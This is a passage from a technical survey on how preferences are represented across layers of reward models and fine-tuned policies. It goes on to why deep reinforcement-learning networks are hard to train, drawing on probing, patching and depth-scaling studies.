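A *probe* is a small model trained to predict labels from the output of one layer while the network stays frozen. The simplest version gives each layer $\ell$ its own scalar head $v_\ell$, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the probe is accurate on new pairs, a small model can extract the preference from that layer. The network up to layer 24, combined with that layer's probe, is also a working reward model.

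A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Rising accuracy means that later layers make information about the responses easier to extract, not that they contain more of it. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the token vectors in layer 24, taken together, can't contain anything about the input that the bottom layer lacked. A more powerful probe would find more of the information in earlier layers.

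A *reward-head readout* involves no training. It applies the finished model's own head $w$ to an earlier layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = w^\top\big(h_\ell^{+} - h_\ell^{-}\big)$$

Here $h_\ell^{+}$ and $h_\ell^{-}$ are the residual stream vectors at the last token of the preferred and the rejected response. The readout is possible because residual connections keep all the layers' outputs in one running sum. It measures how far that sum favours the preferred response in the one direction the head uses, so it misses anything a layer represents in another direction. Suppose a network stores quality in the second entry of its vectors, the head uses only the first entry, and the last layer copies the second entry into the first. A probe would detect the preference in the early layers, but the readout would detect nothing until the last layer.

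### Probing an image generator

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image generator with 38 layers and about 8 billion parameters. The generator receives the prompt and a finished image, with a little noise added to the image because the generator learned from noisy images. The reward model then averages the image tokens' vectors within a layer and passes the average to a small head.

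Probes trained on single layers of a frozen image generator were used to find where preferences are easiest to extract. On HPDv3, a benchmark of human choices between images where guessing would score 50%, accuracy rose from 58.71% at layer 0 to 71.98% at layer 24, which has 13 layers above it, and then fell in the final layers. A generator's last layers compute how to change each patch of a noisy image, which may make an overall judgment harder to extract. In a language reward model, the last layers lead to a score, so the same decline may not occur.

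Combining layers helped only a little. The 38 layers fall into groups based on how similar their outputs are, with a similarity of about 0.94 within a group and 0.71 to 0.75 between groups. A probe on two layers from different groups reached 72.65%, less than a percentage point above the best single layer.

Fine-tuning made much more difference. With the generator frozen, a head of about 10 million parameters reached 72.3% accuracy on HPDv3. When Yang and colleagues also trained the generator's layers, accuracy rose to 77.6%, and on three other benchmarks it rose by 5.8 to 9.5 points. The probes therefore show what the layers encode after pretraining, which preference training can change. The fine-tuned model takes its input from layers 15, 23, 28 and 37. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a version that stops at layer 24, which would have shown whether the top 13 layers improve accuracy.

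They fine-tuned a smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which reached only 71.5%. It has 24 layers and the larger one has 38, but in both generators the width is 64 times the number of layers. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of depth from that of width, and the comparison between Anthropic's models had the same problem.

DiT-Reward also worked as a training signal. Yang and colleagues used it to train the original generator by reinforcement learning, and compared it with HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model. GPT-5 rated images from 18 checkpoints on a ten-point scale. The policy trained with DiT-Reward scored higher at every checkpoint, averaging 7.41 against 7.18. But better access to the middle layers did not prevent over-optimisation. The proxy reward kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked, and faces became rigid and frontal.

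### When a language reward model reaches its verdict

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied reward-head readouts to two 32-layer language reward models: Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B model and ArmoRM, which Hong and colleagues used as their true reward. The test pairs came from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf recorded the first layer at which $\Delta_\ell$ reached half its final value. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of that layer's position across pairs, where 0 is the bottom of the network and 1 is the top.

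| Test pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork's reward model, the preference forms around layer 29 of 32. Late layers in a Pre-LN backbone barely change the residual stream, but they can still change the score, because it depends only on the stream's component along the reward head's weight vector. If that vector has length one, a block that adds a unit vector in the same direction raises the unnormalised score by one, even if the stream is so long that its direction barely changes.

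ArmoRM's earlier verdicts are harder to interpret. Its score combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single head direction, and Nadaf used the average of the 19. The final gaps along that average were only 0.02 to 0.10. When the final gap is that small, random variation in an early layer can easily exceed half of it. Correctness pairs had the smallest gap, the earliest verdicts and the largest spread, as expected if random variation caused the early verdicts.

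### The missing normalisation

Both models apply a final normalisation before the head, but the readout skips it at earlier layers. Because the residual stream grows longer with depth, this can make a verdict look later than it is. Suppose that the stream's length grows in proportion to depth and that the gap between two responses, relative to that length, is already complete at layer 8 of 32. The raw gap then keeps growing with the stream, and it reaches half its final value only at layer 16. (This assumes no normalisation at the top either. If only the final value includes it, the error could go in either direction.)

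The error can change the ranking of the two responses as well as the scale of their scores, because their streams can have different lengths. If the raw scores are 6 for the preferred response and 5 for the rejected one, and their streams have lengths 3 and 2, dividing by length gives 2.0 and 2.5, so the rejected response scores higher.

Nadaf argues that skipping the normalisation affects only absolute magnitudes, which the analysis never compares across layers. But finding the layer where a gap reaches half its final value does compare magnitudes across layers. Nadaf also reports that applying the normalisation at every layer makes no practical difference to the depths, and the claim that the preference emerges late depends on that check. Growth in the stream's length alone could move the halfway point to 0.90 only if the length doubled over the last tenth of the network.

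### Patching the reward model

A readout can't establish that a layer causes the verdict, so Nadaf also used *activation patching*. This method runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one block's output with its output for the rejected response. The resulting change measures how much the score depends on that block. Nadaf compared patching with *attribution*, which projects each block's contribution to the stream onto the head.

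Attribution and patching gave different results. By attribution, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested, for both models. Patching took much more computation, so Nadaf tried it on only one pair per category. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution gave the last feed-forward block a contribution of 5.6 to the score gap, but patching that block had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.

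Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, since parallel paths can make up for a missing late block but not for an early one. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because only the final normalisation comes after it. The real reason may be how the library lines up the two responses. It copies activations token by token, up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activation. The head uses only that token, so patching the last block can't change the score.

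The score change of 30 also looks suspiciously large. Replacing the whole preferred response with the rejected one would change the score by the gap between them, which averaged 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. A patch that changes the score by several times that amount has probably put the network in a state that no real text produces. The patching results are therefore a weak reason to doubt that the verdict forms late.

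### Which policy layers change?

A policy has no reward head, so researchers compare it before and after training instead. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, ran Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One layer at a time, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's hidden states into the base model and measured the change in

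$$\log p(y_w\mid x) - \log p(y_l\mid x)$$

The effect was concentrated in the middle of the 16 layers, around layer 8, with little in the early or late ones.

Chaudhury's experiment doesn't isolate a layer, which weakens the conclusion that preference training acts through a few middle layers. With residual connections, the hidden states at layer 8 are the running sum of everything computed up to that point. If the patch replaces that sum, as the description suggests, it includes the contributions of all nine tuned layers from 0 to 8. Patching the last layer should then make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that the tuned model's preference for the chosen responses is barely stronger than the base model's.

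The supporting regression is also weak. It uses LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from how much each layer's activations differ between the two models. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger differences went with smaller effects. LASSO tends to keep just one of several correlated predictors, and neighbouring layers are closely correlated.

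Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something quite different in GPT2-medium, a 24-layer model that they trained with DPO to be less toxic. The training set had 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, though validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

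After DPO, every weight matrix and vector in the network had barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its old value. To explain how such small changes could matter, Lee and colleagues looked at the feed-forward blocks. Each block sums thousands of *value vectors*, and a matching *key vector* determines how strongly the stream activates each one. Some value vectors promote toxic words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged but shifted the stream so that it activated them less.

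The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. GPT2-medium has 4,096 of them per layer, or about 78,000 below layer 19, where one of the most toxic vectors sits. If each contributes a small shift in the same direction, the total is about 78,000 times one shift, compared with about 280 times if the directions were random. Lee and colleagues could also undo the training by multiplying just seven toxic key vectors by ten, which brought toxicity back to 0.458.

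### Why the two studies differ

| | Chaudhury | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | GPT2-medium, 24 layers |
| Training | Meta's full instruction tuning | DPO alone |
| Task | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Avoiding toxic words |
| Measurement | Effect of copied activations | Changes in weights and in the stream |
| Finding | Effect peaks near layer 8 | Small changes in all layers |

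Part of the difference comes from measuring weights in one case and activations in the other. Equally small weight changes can have very unequal effects, so a middle-layer peak in activations is possible even if the weights changed in every layer. But if every layer added the same small offset, the effect wouldn't peak in the middle as Chaudhury found. The offsets would accumulate, so copying the residual stream from a higher layer would carry over more of them and have a larger effect.

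The training differs just as much. Chaudhury labels the tuned model as a DPO model in one figure but elsewhere says it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. Meta's published recipe uses both, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of preference learning from those of learning to follow instructions. The task may matter too, because the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19 of GPT2-medium, and a shift that keeps the residual stream from activating them has to come from earlier layers.

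Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty spreads the change across layers. They contrast their result with an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning, without such a penalty, mostly added "wrappers" in late layers. But DPO's built-in KL penalty applies to the policy's output probabilities, so it penalises one large weight change and many small ones equally if the outputs are identical. A small learning rate seems a simpler explanation, especially with an optimiser like Adam, which moves every weight by a similar amount. Training the same model with and without the KL term at the same learning rate would help decide between the two explanations.

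A change could also work in layers other than those where training puts it. Lee and colleagues subtracted a toxicity direction from the last layer of GPT2-medium without further training, and toxicity fell to 0.245, most of the way to DPO's 0.208, with nearly the same perplexity.

### Newer evidence from six training methods

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, while DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO learn directly from labelled responses. They used a linear probe at each layer to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

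Probe accuracy tended to be highest in the early-middle or middle-late layers, whatever the method. KTO and GRPO made the responses easier for the probe to separate, PPO and SimPO changed little, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. ORPO may have had this effect because it severely degraded the Llama model, whose score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12. DPO's Llama model scored 6.45, slightly above the original, so a policy's preferences can become harder to probe without a loss of quality.

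These results fit the middle-layer account better than the view that preferences are encoded in the top layers, but they aren't strong evidence about which parts of the model training changes. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the probes may have found preferences that were already there. Sinha and colleagues also trained only small low-rank additions to the attention matrices, so the feed-forward weights, where Lee and colleagues traced the shift, could not change.

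### Feeding the policy's last layer to the reward model

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) make practical use of a policy's deep layers in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. They first compared the policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. Responses with different preference labels had less similar states than responses with the same label, and this gap widened with depth. This shows that deep states vary with preference, but the similarity gap does not measure how accurately a probe could predict preferences from them.

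Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's last-layer states while the policy trains. An attention module uses the reward model's own final vector $H$ to select information from those states and produces a second vector $\hat H$. The scalar head then receives a mixture:

$$H_{\text{mix}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\!\left(\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T} + \tfrac12,\ \Omega\right)$$

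Here $t$ is the current training round, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and $\Omega$ is a minimum weight for the original vector. The mixture starts as $H$ alone and, if $\Omega$ is at most one half, gives both vectors equal weight halfway through training. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the head but leaves the reward model's backbone frozen.

Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, a score-function algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by between 5.2% and 8.0%, or between 2.9% and 6.1% after correcting for length. Longer answers therefore probably account for some of the raw gain. On a summarisation task, the win rate rose by 6.3%.

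R2M needs no new human labels because it treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model ranks those two wrongly, this training reinforces the mistake. The gains still suggest that the policy's states are useful. But R2M uses the last layer, which builds on all the layers below it, so the gains can't show that a middle layer would have been worse.

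### Are the late layers needed?

None of these experiments shows that a reward model needs its late layers. Skywork's finished model does seem to depend on them, because its head uses a direction along which the preferred response scores higher only near the top. Removing the last few layers while keeping that head would probably ruin the scores. But the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the final score, so training put no pressure on earlier layers to separate the responses along that direction. A new head on layer 20 or 24 might recover most of the preference information, as a probe on layer 24 did in the frozen image generator.

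One could test which layers a reward model needs by keeping the first 16, the first 24 or all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a new head to each version and fine-tuning all three on the same comparisons. If the 24-layer version ranked new pairs as accurately as the full one and was no easier for a policy to exploit, the last eight layers would be unnecessary for scoring. The result would not apply directly to policies, which need their top layers to choose the next word as well as to represent which answer people prefer.

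## What happens when reinforcement-learning policies are made deeper?

Unlike a language policy, a control policy usually starts from random weights, so its designer can choose any depth, but most designers use two to five layers. The experiments below show why, and what changes when researchers use more. They come from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward follows a fixed rule, and none uses preference labels. Several vary depth at a fixed width, which is rare in work on reward models.

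### Exploding gradients in actor-critic agents

*Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) tested whether the design that made very deep image and language models possible also works for control. Bjorck and colleagues took two agents that learn from camera images, one based on soft actor-critic (SAC) and the other on DDPG, an older relative. By default, each agent's actor (the policy) and critic (which estimates future reward) are plain stacks with two hidden layers. They replaced these stacks with Pre-LN residual blocks, four in the critic and two in the actor, and ran the SAC agent on 15 simulated tasks with ten random seeds each.

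Making policies deeper often reduced performance, sometimes to almost nothing, and improved it on only a handful of tasks. Going from two to four hidden layers in a plain stack of the same width also gave mixed results.

On a task where the larger network failed, its critic's loss rose far above the small network's. This suggests that overfitting wasn't the cause, because an overfitted critic should have a low loss on its own stored data. Overfitting had seemed plausible because each agent learned from only 500,000 samples. The gradient norms also grew during training, with large spikes, especially in the actor.

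Bjorck and colleagues blame the route of the actor's gradient, which runs through the critic and therefore gets multiplied by the critic's Jacobian. In a plain stack, that Jacobian can be as large as the product of the most that each layer can stretch a vector. *Spectral normalisation*, a technique from image generation, limits this product by dividing each weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector:

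$$\hat W = \frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}, \qquad \sigma_{\max}(W) \approx u^\top W v$$

Computing the singular value exactly at every step would be slow, so the algorithm keeps two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and refines them as training proceeds. It sets $v$ to $W^\top u$ and then $u$ to $Wv$, rescaling each to length one.

Suppose $W$ stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.5. After normalisation, the factors are 1 and 0.17. Over ten such layers, a vector in the first direction keeps its length, while one in the second shrinks by a factor of 60 million. Spectral normalisation therefore prevents exploding gradients in a plain stack, but not vanishing ones.

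Bjorck and colleagues applied it to every linear layer of both networks except the first and last. With the DDPG agent, the average scores were:

| Task | Default network | Residual blocks | Residual blocks with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
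| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

With the SAC agent, the larger network with spectral normalisation averaged higher than the default network on all 15 tasks, although results often varied widely across seeds.

The remedy clearly worked, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. The bound on the critic's slope applies to a plain stack of layers, whereas a residual block's gain can reach 2 even if the layers it bypasses have a gain of 1, and the gain of four blocks can reach 16. Bjorck and colleagues also normalised the actor and the critic together. Since the critic's loss had blown up, the problem may have started in the critic's training rather than in the gradient it passed to the actor.

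### Vanishing gradients when the targets change

Plain deep stacks can fail in the opposite way. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) first showed this outside reinforcement learning, with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier had six convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of varying depth and width. With fixed labels, networks of every size fitted the data and had stable gradient norms.

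They then periodically shuffled the training labels. Shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, but deeper ones collapsed, and the gradient norms shrank as depth and width increased. The same deep networks had learned the fixed labels, so they were trainable at the start, and training on changing labels must have damaged them.

Reinforcement learning is inherently non-stationary in this way. The policy's data change as it improves, and many algorithms also use *bootstrapping*, training a network towards targets that depend on its own predictions. One such algorithm is the recent PQN, which estimates the value of each action in a game. On two Atari games, PQN scored well with a shallow stack, but its scores and gradient norms collapsed with deeper stacks. PQN already uses layer normalisation, so that alone does not prevent the collapse. DQN and Rainbow, two older algorithms without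 layer normalisation, also got worse as their networks grew.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues label their networks only as small, medium and large. If the image encoder has the usual 3,136 outputs, the parameter counts, from 2.4 million to 80 million, match networks with 4, 8 and 12 hidden layers and widths of 512, 1,536 and 2,560 respectively. If so, the collapse happens at a depth that would be ordinary in a language model, though these networks lack residual connections.

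The collapsed networks had several other defects:

- More of their neurons were dormant, with outputs near zero on a whole batch of data.
- The outputs of the last hidden layer varied in fewer independent directions.
- The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights, was close to zero.

These measurements are consistent with each other, but they don't identify a cause. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and once it has gone silent, it passes back no gradient, adds no variety to the outputs and contributes no curvature. Silent units could therefore cause all the other symptoms, but something else may have silenced them.

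### Shorter routes and better steps

The first remedy Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose is *multi-skip connections*, which feed the image encoder's output directly into every layer of the stack. An ordinary residual connection bypasses one block at a time, whereas multi-skip connections let the gradient from any layer reach the encoder without crossing the layers in between.

To test this, they took a network with five residual blocks and varied how many received the encoder's output. They measured the human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human player, over ten Atari games. The average rose from 0.25 with one connected block to 0.33, 0.41, 0.47 and finally 0.58 with all five.

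The connections keep a deep network trainable, but they also give the top layer all the information that a very shallow network would have. A deep network could therefore score well even if its middle layers contribute little. Scores that stay stable as depth increases are thus weaker evidence that depth helps than rising scores would be.

The second remedy changes the optimiser and leaves the network alone. Second-order optimisers take the curvature of the loss into account:

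$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ a matrix of curvatures. For the loss $0.005x^2$ at $x=1$, the gradient and the curvature are both 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves $x$ by 0.001, while the second-order step moves it by 0.1, so a flat loss surface doesn't necessarily stop learning.

For one layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $H$ would have 69 billion entries. *Kron*, the optimiser in these experiments, approximates it with two 512 by 512 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, which together have about half a million entries. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it can't correct for a flat direction that involves many weights at once.

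With the Kron optimiser, PQN's plain stacks stayed trainable at every size tested, but training took much longer. The largest network took 7 hours 42 minutes, compared with 1 hour 27 minutes under the default optimiser.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues then added both remedies to PQN and ran all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, with three seeds and 200 million frames. The new agent beat the original in 90% of the games, with a median relative improvement of 83.27%. For PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm also common in RLHF, they added layer normalisation as well. The modified PPO did better in 83.64% of games, with a median improvement of 31.40%. These comparisons change several things at once, so they show that the combined changes help but don't establish that a deep policy plays better than a well-trained shallow one.

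The learning rate explains part of the collapse. The baseline used default settings. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried nine simpler fixes on the ten-game set, and eight of them, including weight decay and a different activation function, left the average score below that of random play. The ninth raised the learning rate twelvefold and brought the average to about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for the combined remedies. It beat the combined remedies in one game, Kung Fu Master. Tuning the rate for each depth would probably narrow the gap further but seems unlikely to close it.

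Residual connections and layer normalisation were also not enough in a newer test of SimBa, a network design for control that has both. On four difficult walking and running tasks, SAC and DDPG agents with SimBa networks got worse as the networks grew, with critics of two to eight blocks. They improved when trained with the Kron optimiser instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. This agrees with what Bjorck and colleagues found four years earlier.

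The two remedies also generally helped when agents learned from a fixed dataset, although the bootstrapped targets still change in that setting. These results suggest that non-stationarity isn't the only reason deep networks struggle, though it may well make them harder to train.

### A thousand layers

The largest gains from depth come from an algorithm that does not bootstrap. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which trains a simulated body to reach whatever goal it receives, without demonstrations or a reward function to guide it. The critic consists of two networks. One encodes the current state and action as a vector $\phi(s,a)$, the other encodes a goal as $\psi(g)$, and the score is higher when the vectors are closer:

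$$f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which training would push matching pairs apart.) For each state and action, the matching goal $g_i$ is a state that the body reached later in the same run. The other goals come from other runs. The critic learns to pick out the matching one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

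With 512 candidate goals, a critic that guesses uniformly at random has a loss of $\log 512$, or about 6.2, per example. Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose actions that raise the critic's score for the policy's goal.

Each residual block has four units, each with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The result of the residual addition isn't normalised, so gradients can still flow directly through the residual connections, as they do under Pre-LN. Wang and colleagues measure depth in linear layers, so a 64-layer network has 16 blocks. They deepened the policy and both parts of the critic together, from 4 layers to 8, 16, 32 and 64. The table shows how many of 1,000 time steps the body spent near its goal in five of the ten environments.

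| Environment | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The ratios can mislead when the starting score is close to zero. For example, after a thousandfold gain in Humanoid Big Maze, the humanoid is still away from its goal more than 94% of the time. The increase from 12.6 to 649 in the plain Humanoid task is much more impressive.

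Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. A humanoid with a 4-layer policy fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer policy walked upright. In a maze with a wall, a 256-layer policy learned to vault over it. Wang and colleagues then increased the depth to 1,024 layers in that maze, and performance kept rising. At that depth the actor's loss exploded as soon as training began, so they kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for the 4-layer networks.

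They also compared depth directly with width in three environments. In all three, a network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 2,048. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the deeper network had only about a thirtieth as many weights, and extra parameters can't explain its advantage. This is some of the cleanest evidence that depth itself helps in reinforcement learning.

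The residual connections were necessary, removing layer normalisation made performance much worse, and replacing Swish with ReLU limited the gains from depth. Larger batches helped deep networks but made little difference to shallow ones. The best network to deepen depended on the task. Deepening the critic mattered more in Arm Push Easy, deepening the actor mattered more in Ant Big Maze, and both had to be deeper in Humanoid.

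A better policy also collects better data, so Wang and colleagues separated depth's effect on learning from its effect on data collection. They let one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped a network learn more from good data, but couldn't make up for poor data.

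When policies were trained on fixed datasets, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and improved it slightly in the third. A policy can't explore when its data are fixed, so better exploration could explain much of the gain in the main experiment.

The same increase in depth helped little with algorithms that bootstrap. SAC and TD3, another actor-critic method, gained nothing or got worse beyond 4 layers, even with a technique that relabels failed attempts as successful attempts at reaching a different goal. Deep contrastive learning beat every alternative in eight of the ten environments. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, it did not beat SAC with a small network.

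### Sixteen layers in place of sixty-four

Some of those extra layers may be unnecessary. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, let training decide where the residual connections go. Under ANCRe, block $j$ receives a weighted average of all the earlier outputs instead of their running sum:

$$\text{input}_j = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad \sum_{i<j} p_{ij} = 1, \qquad p_{ij} \ge 0$$

The network learns the weights $p_{ij}$ along with its other parameters. The rule resembles the attention residuals that made good use of depth in *DepthBench*, and it adds very few parameters. For example, a 16-layer network made of four-layer blocks needs only ten of these weights.

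In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four of the contrastive tasks (Humanoid, Ant Big Maze, Arm Push Hard and Arm Binpick Hard), a rewired 16-layer network matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer residual network. The evidence is one set of learning curves, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the result holds up, the jumps in performance at particular depths don't mark the limit of what a shallower network can represent. Adding layers may partly have been an inefficient way to make the network easier to train.

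A theoretical result supports this reading. In a three-layer network without nonlinearities, a shortcut around the first two layers makes the error fall exponentially from any small enough starting weights. With a shortcut around only the first layer, the error can fall as slowly as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. But a linear network computes a linear function at any depth, so the theorem covers ease of training and not what depth adds to a network's abilities.

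The best pattern of connections also seems to depend on the task. In a 350-million-parameter language model, Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed pattern, similar to multi-skip connections, in which every layer received the outputs of the first layer and the previous one. This gave a perplexity of 19.94, worse than the 19.00 from ordinary residual connections and the 18.32 from ANCRe.

### Why a contrastive critic may tolerate depth better

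A bootstrapped critic learns from a target that contains its own estimate of the next state:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{error} = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, often 0.99. Suppose an update raises $Q(s,a)$ by $\delta$ to reduce a positive error. Successive states look alike, so the update also raises $Q(s',a')$, by $k\delta$. The error then changes by $(\gamma k - 1)\,\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if $k$ is 0.5, the error shrinks by only about half of $\delta$. If $k$ is more than about 1.01, the error grows, and the next update increases it further.

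Most implementations compute the target with a delayed copy of the critic, which slows this feedback but doesn't remove it. A deep critic whose output is very sensitive to its weights and inputs could have large values of $k$ in some states. That would explain why limiting the network's slope, for example with spectral normalisation, helps.

The contrastive loss takes its labels from the data. A goal counts as a match if the agent reached it in the same run, so changing the critic's weights doesn't change the labels. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score also stays between −1 and 1, because it is the goal's predicted probability, minus 1 if the goal is the match. With a squared error on bootstrapped values, the gradient grows in proportion to the error.

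With two candidates, the contrastive loss becomes $-\log\sigma(f_1 - f_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss. Training a reward model therefore resembles contrastive learning more than value learning, with fixed labels and an error factor that never exceeds one. This may partly explain why an 80-layer reward model like WorldPM trains smoothly while value networks with a dozen layers collapse, although WorldPM also has residual connections and a pretrained backbone.

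Bootstrapping is a plausible but incomplete explanation. It seems to make depth harder to use, but imitation methods don't bootstrap either, and they didn't consistently benefit from depth in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Learning to imitate the actions that led to a goal improved with depth in a few settings, while plain imitation of an expert did not. Deep bootstrapped critics can also learn when trained with the Kron optimiser or spectral normalisation.

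### Loss of plasticity

The deep classifiers that stopped learning after their labels changed had lost *plasticity*. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, define this as being unable to optimise an objective as well as a freshly initialised network could. They find several independent causes, and layer normalisation repairs only some of the damage:

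| Change during training | Consequence | Effect of layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs to the activation functions drift | Units fall silent or behave linearly | Largely prevents it |
| The weights keep growing | New tasks become harder to learn | Does not stop it |
| The targets have a large average | One direction dominates the features | Reduces the harm |

The inputs to the network's units drift most just after the task changes. The network is then confident about answers that are now wrong, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to reduce that confidence everywhere. Many updates therefore push a unit's input in the same direction for every example. A ReLU unit whose input is always negative always outputs zero and passes no gradient. One whose input is always positive still passes gradients, but it acts as a linear unit. Layer normalisation counteracts the drift by resetting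 the mean and spread of these inputs.

Layer normalisation can't stop the weights from growing, but it changes how their growth does harm. If the weights feeding a normalised layer double, the layer's output stays the same but their gradient halves. With plain gradient descent, the step is then half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the step changes the layer's function only a quarter as much. In networks with normalisation, Lyle and colleagues found that performance on new tasks declined steadily as the weights grew. Weight decay limits this growth, and combining it with layer normalisation preserved plasticity well in their supervised tests. In reinforcement learning on Atari, however, this kind of penalty interfered with learning, while layer normalisation alone gave modest gains.

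The average of the targets matters because it can become large as rewards add up over time. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the value of a state is about 100, while the difference between a good action and a bad one may be only about 1. One dominant direction in the network's features then represents the constant 100, which makes small differences harder to learn. Lyle and colleagues produced the same damage in a fixed regression task by adding a large constant to the targets.

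Lyle and colleagues removed the problem in their test with $\gamma = 0.99$ by turning the regression into classification. The network predicts probabilities over a grid of possible values, so a target of 100.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 100 and 0.3 on 101. This is another reason to suspect that deep networks work better with classification losses, including the contrastive loss, though Lyle and colleagues did not test that loss.

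How suddenly the task changes also matters. Randomising 1% of the labels at a time barely affected the network, but randomising 10% at a time caused a much faster decline, even though the total number of changed labels was the same.

A cruder remedy is to reset the networks to random weights at intervals and let them relearn from stored experience. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) compared resets and layer normalisation in SAC agents on three control tasks, adding noise to the observations or the actions and resetting every 200,000 steps. On the combined score across tasks, resets alone beat the two combined at every level of observation noise, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. With noisy actions, the combination did better than resets alone, so the two methods are not interchangeable and combining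 them does not always help. In the hardest settings, the main problem was diverging critic values rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

### When the reward model keeps changing

In online preference-based control, the reward is non-stationary too. The policy acts for a while, an annotator or scripted teacher compares some segments of its behaviour, the reward model is refit to the enlarged set of comparisons, and the policy trains on the new scores. PEBBLE, the algorithm behind many of these systems, also recalculates the reward of every stored step after each refit, so the critic's targets change even for old experience.

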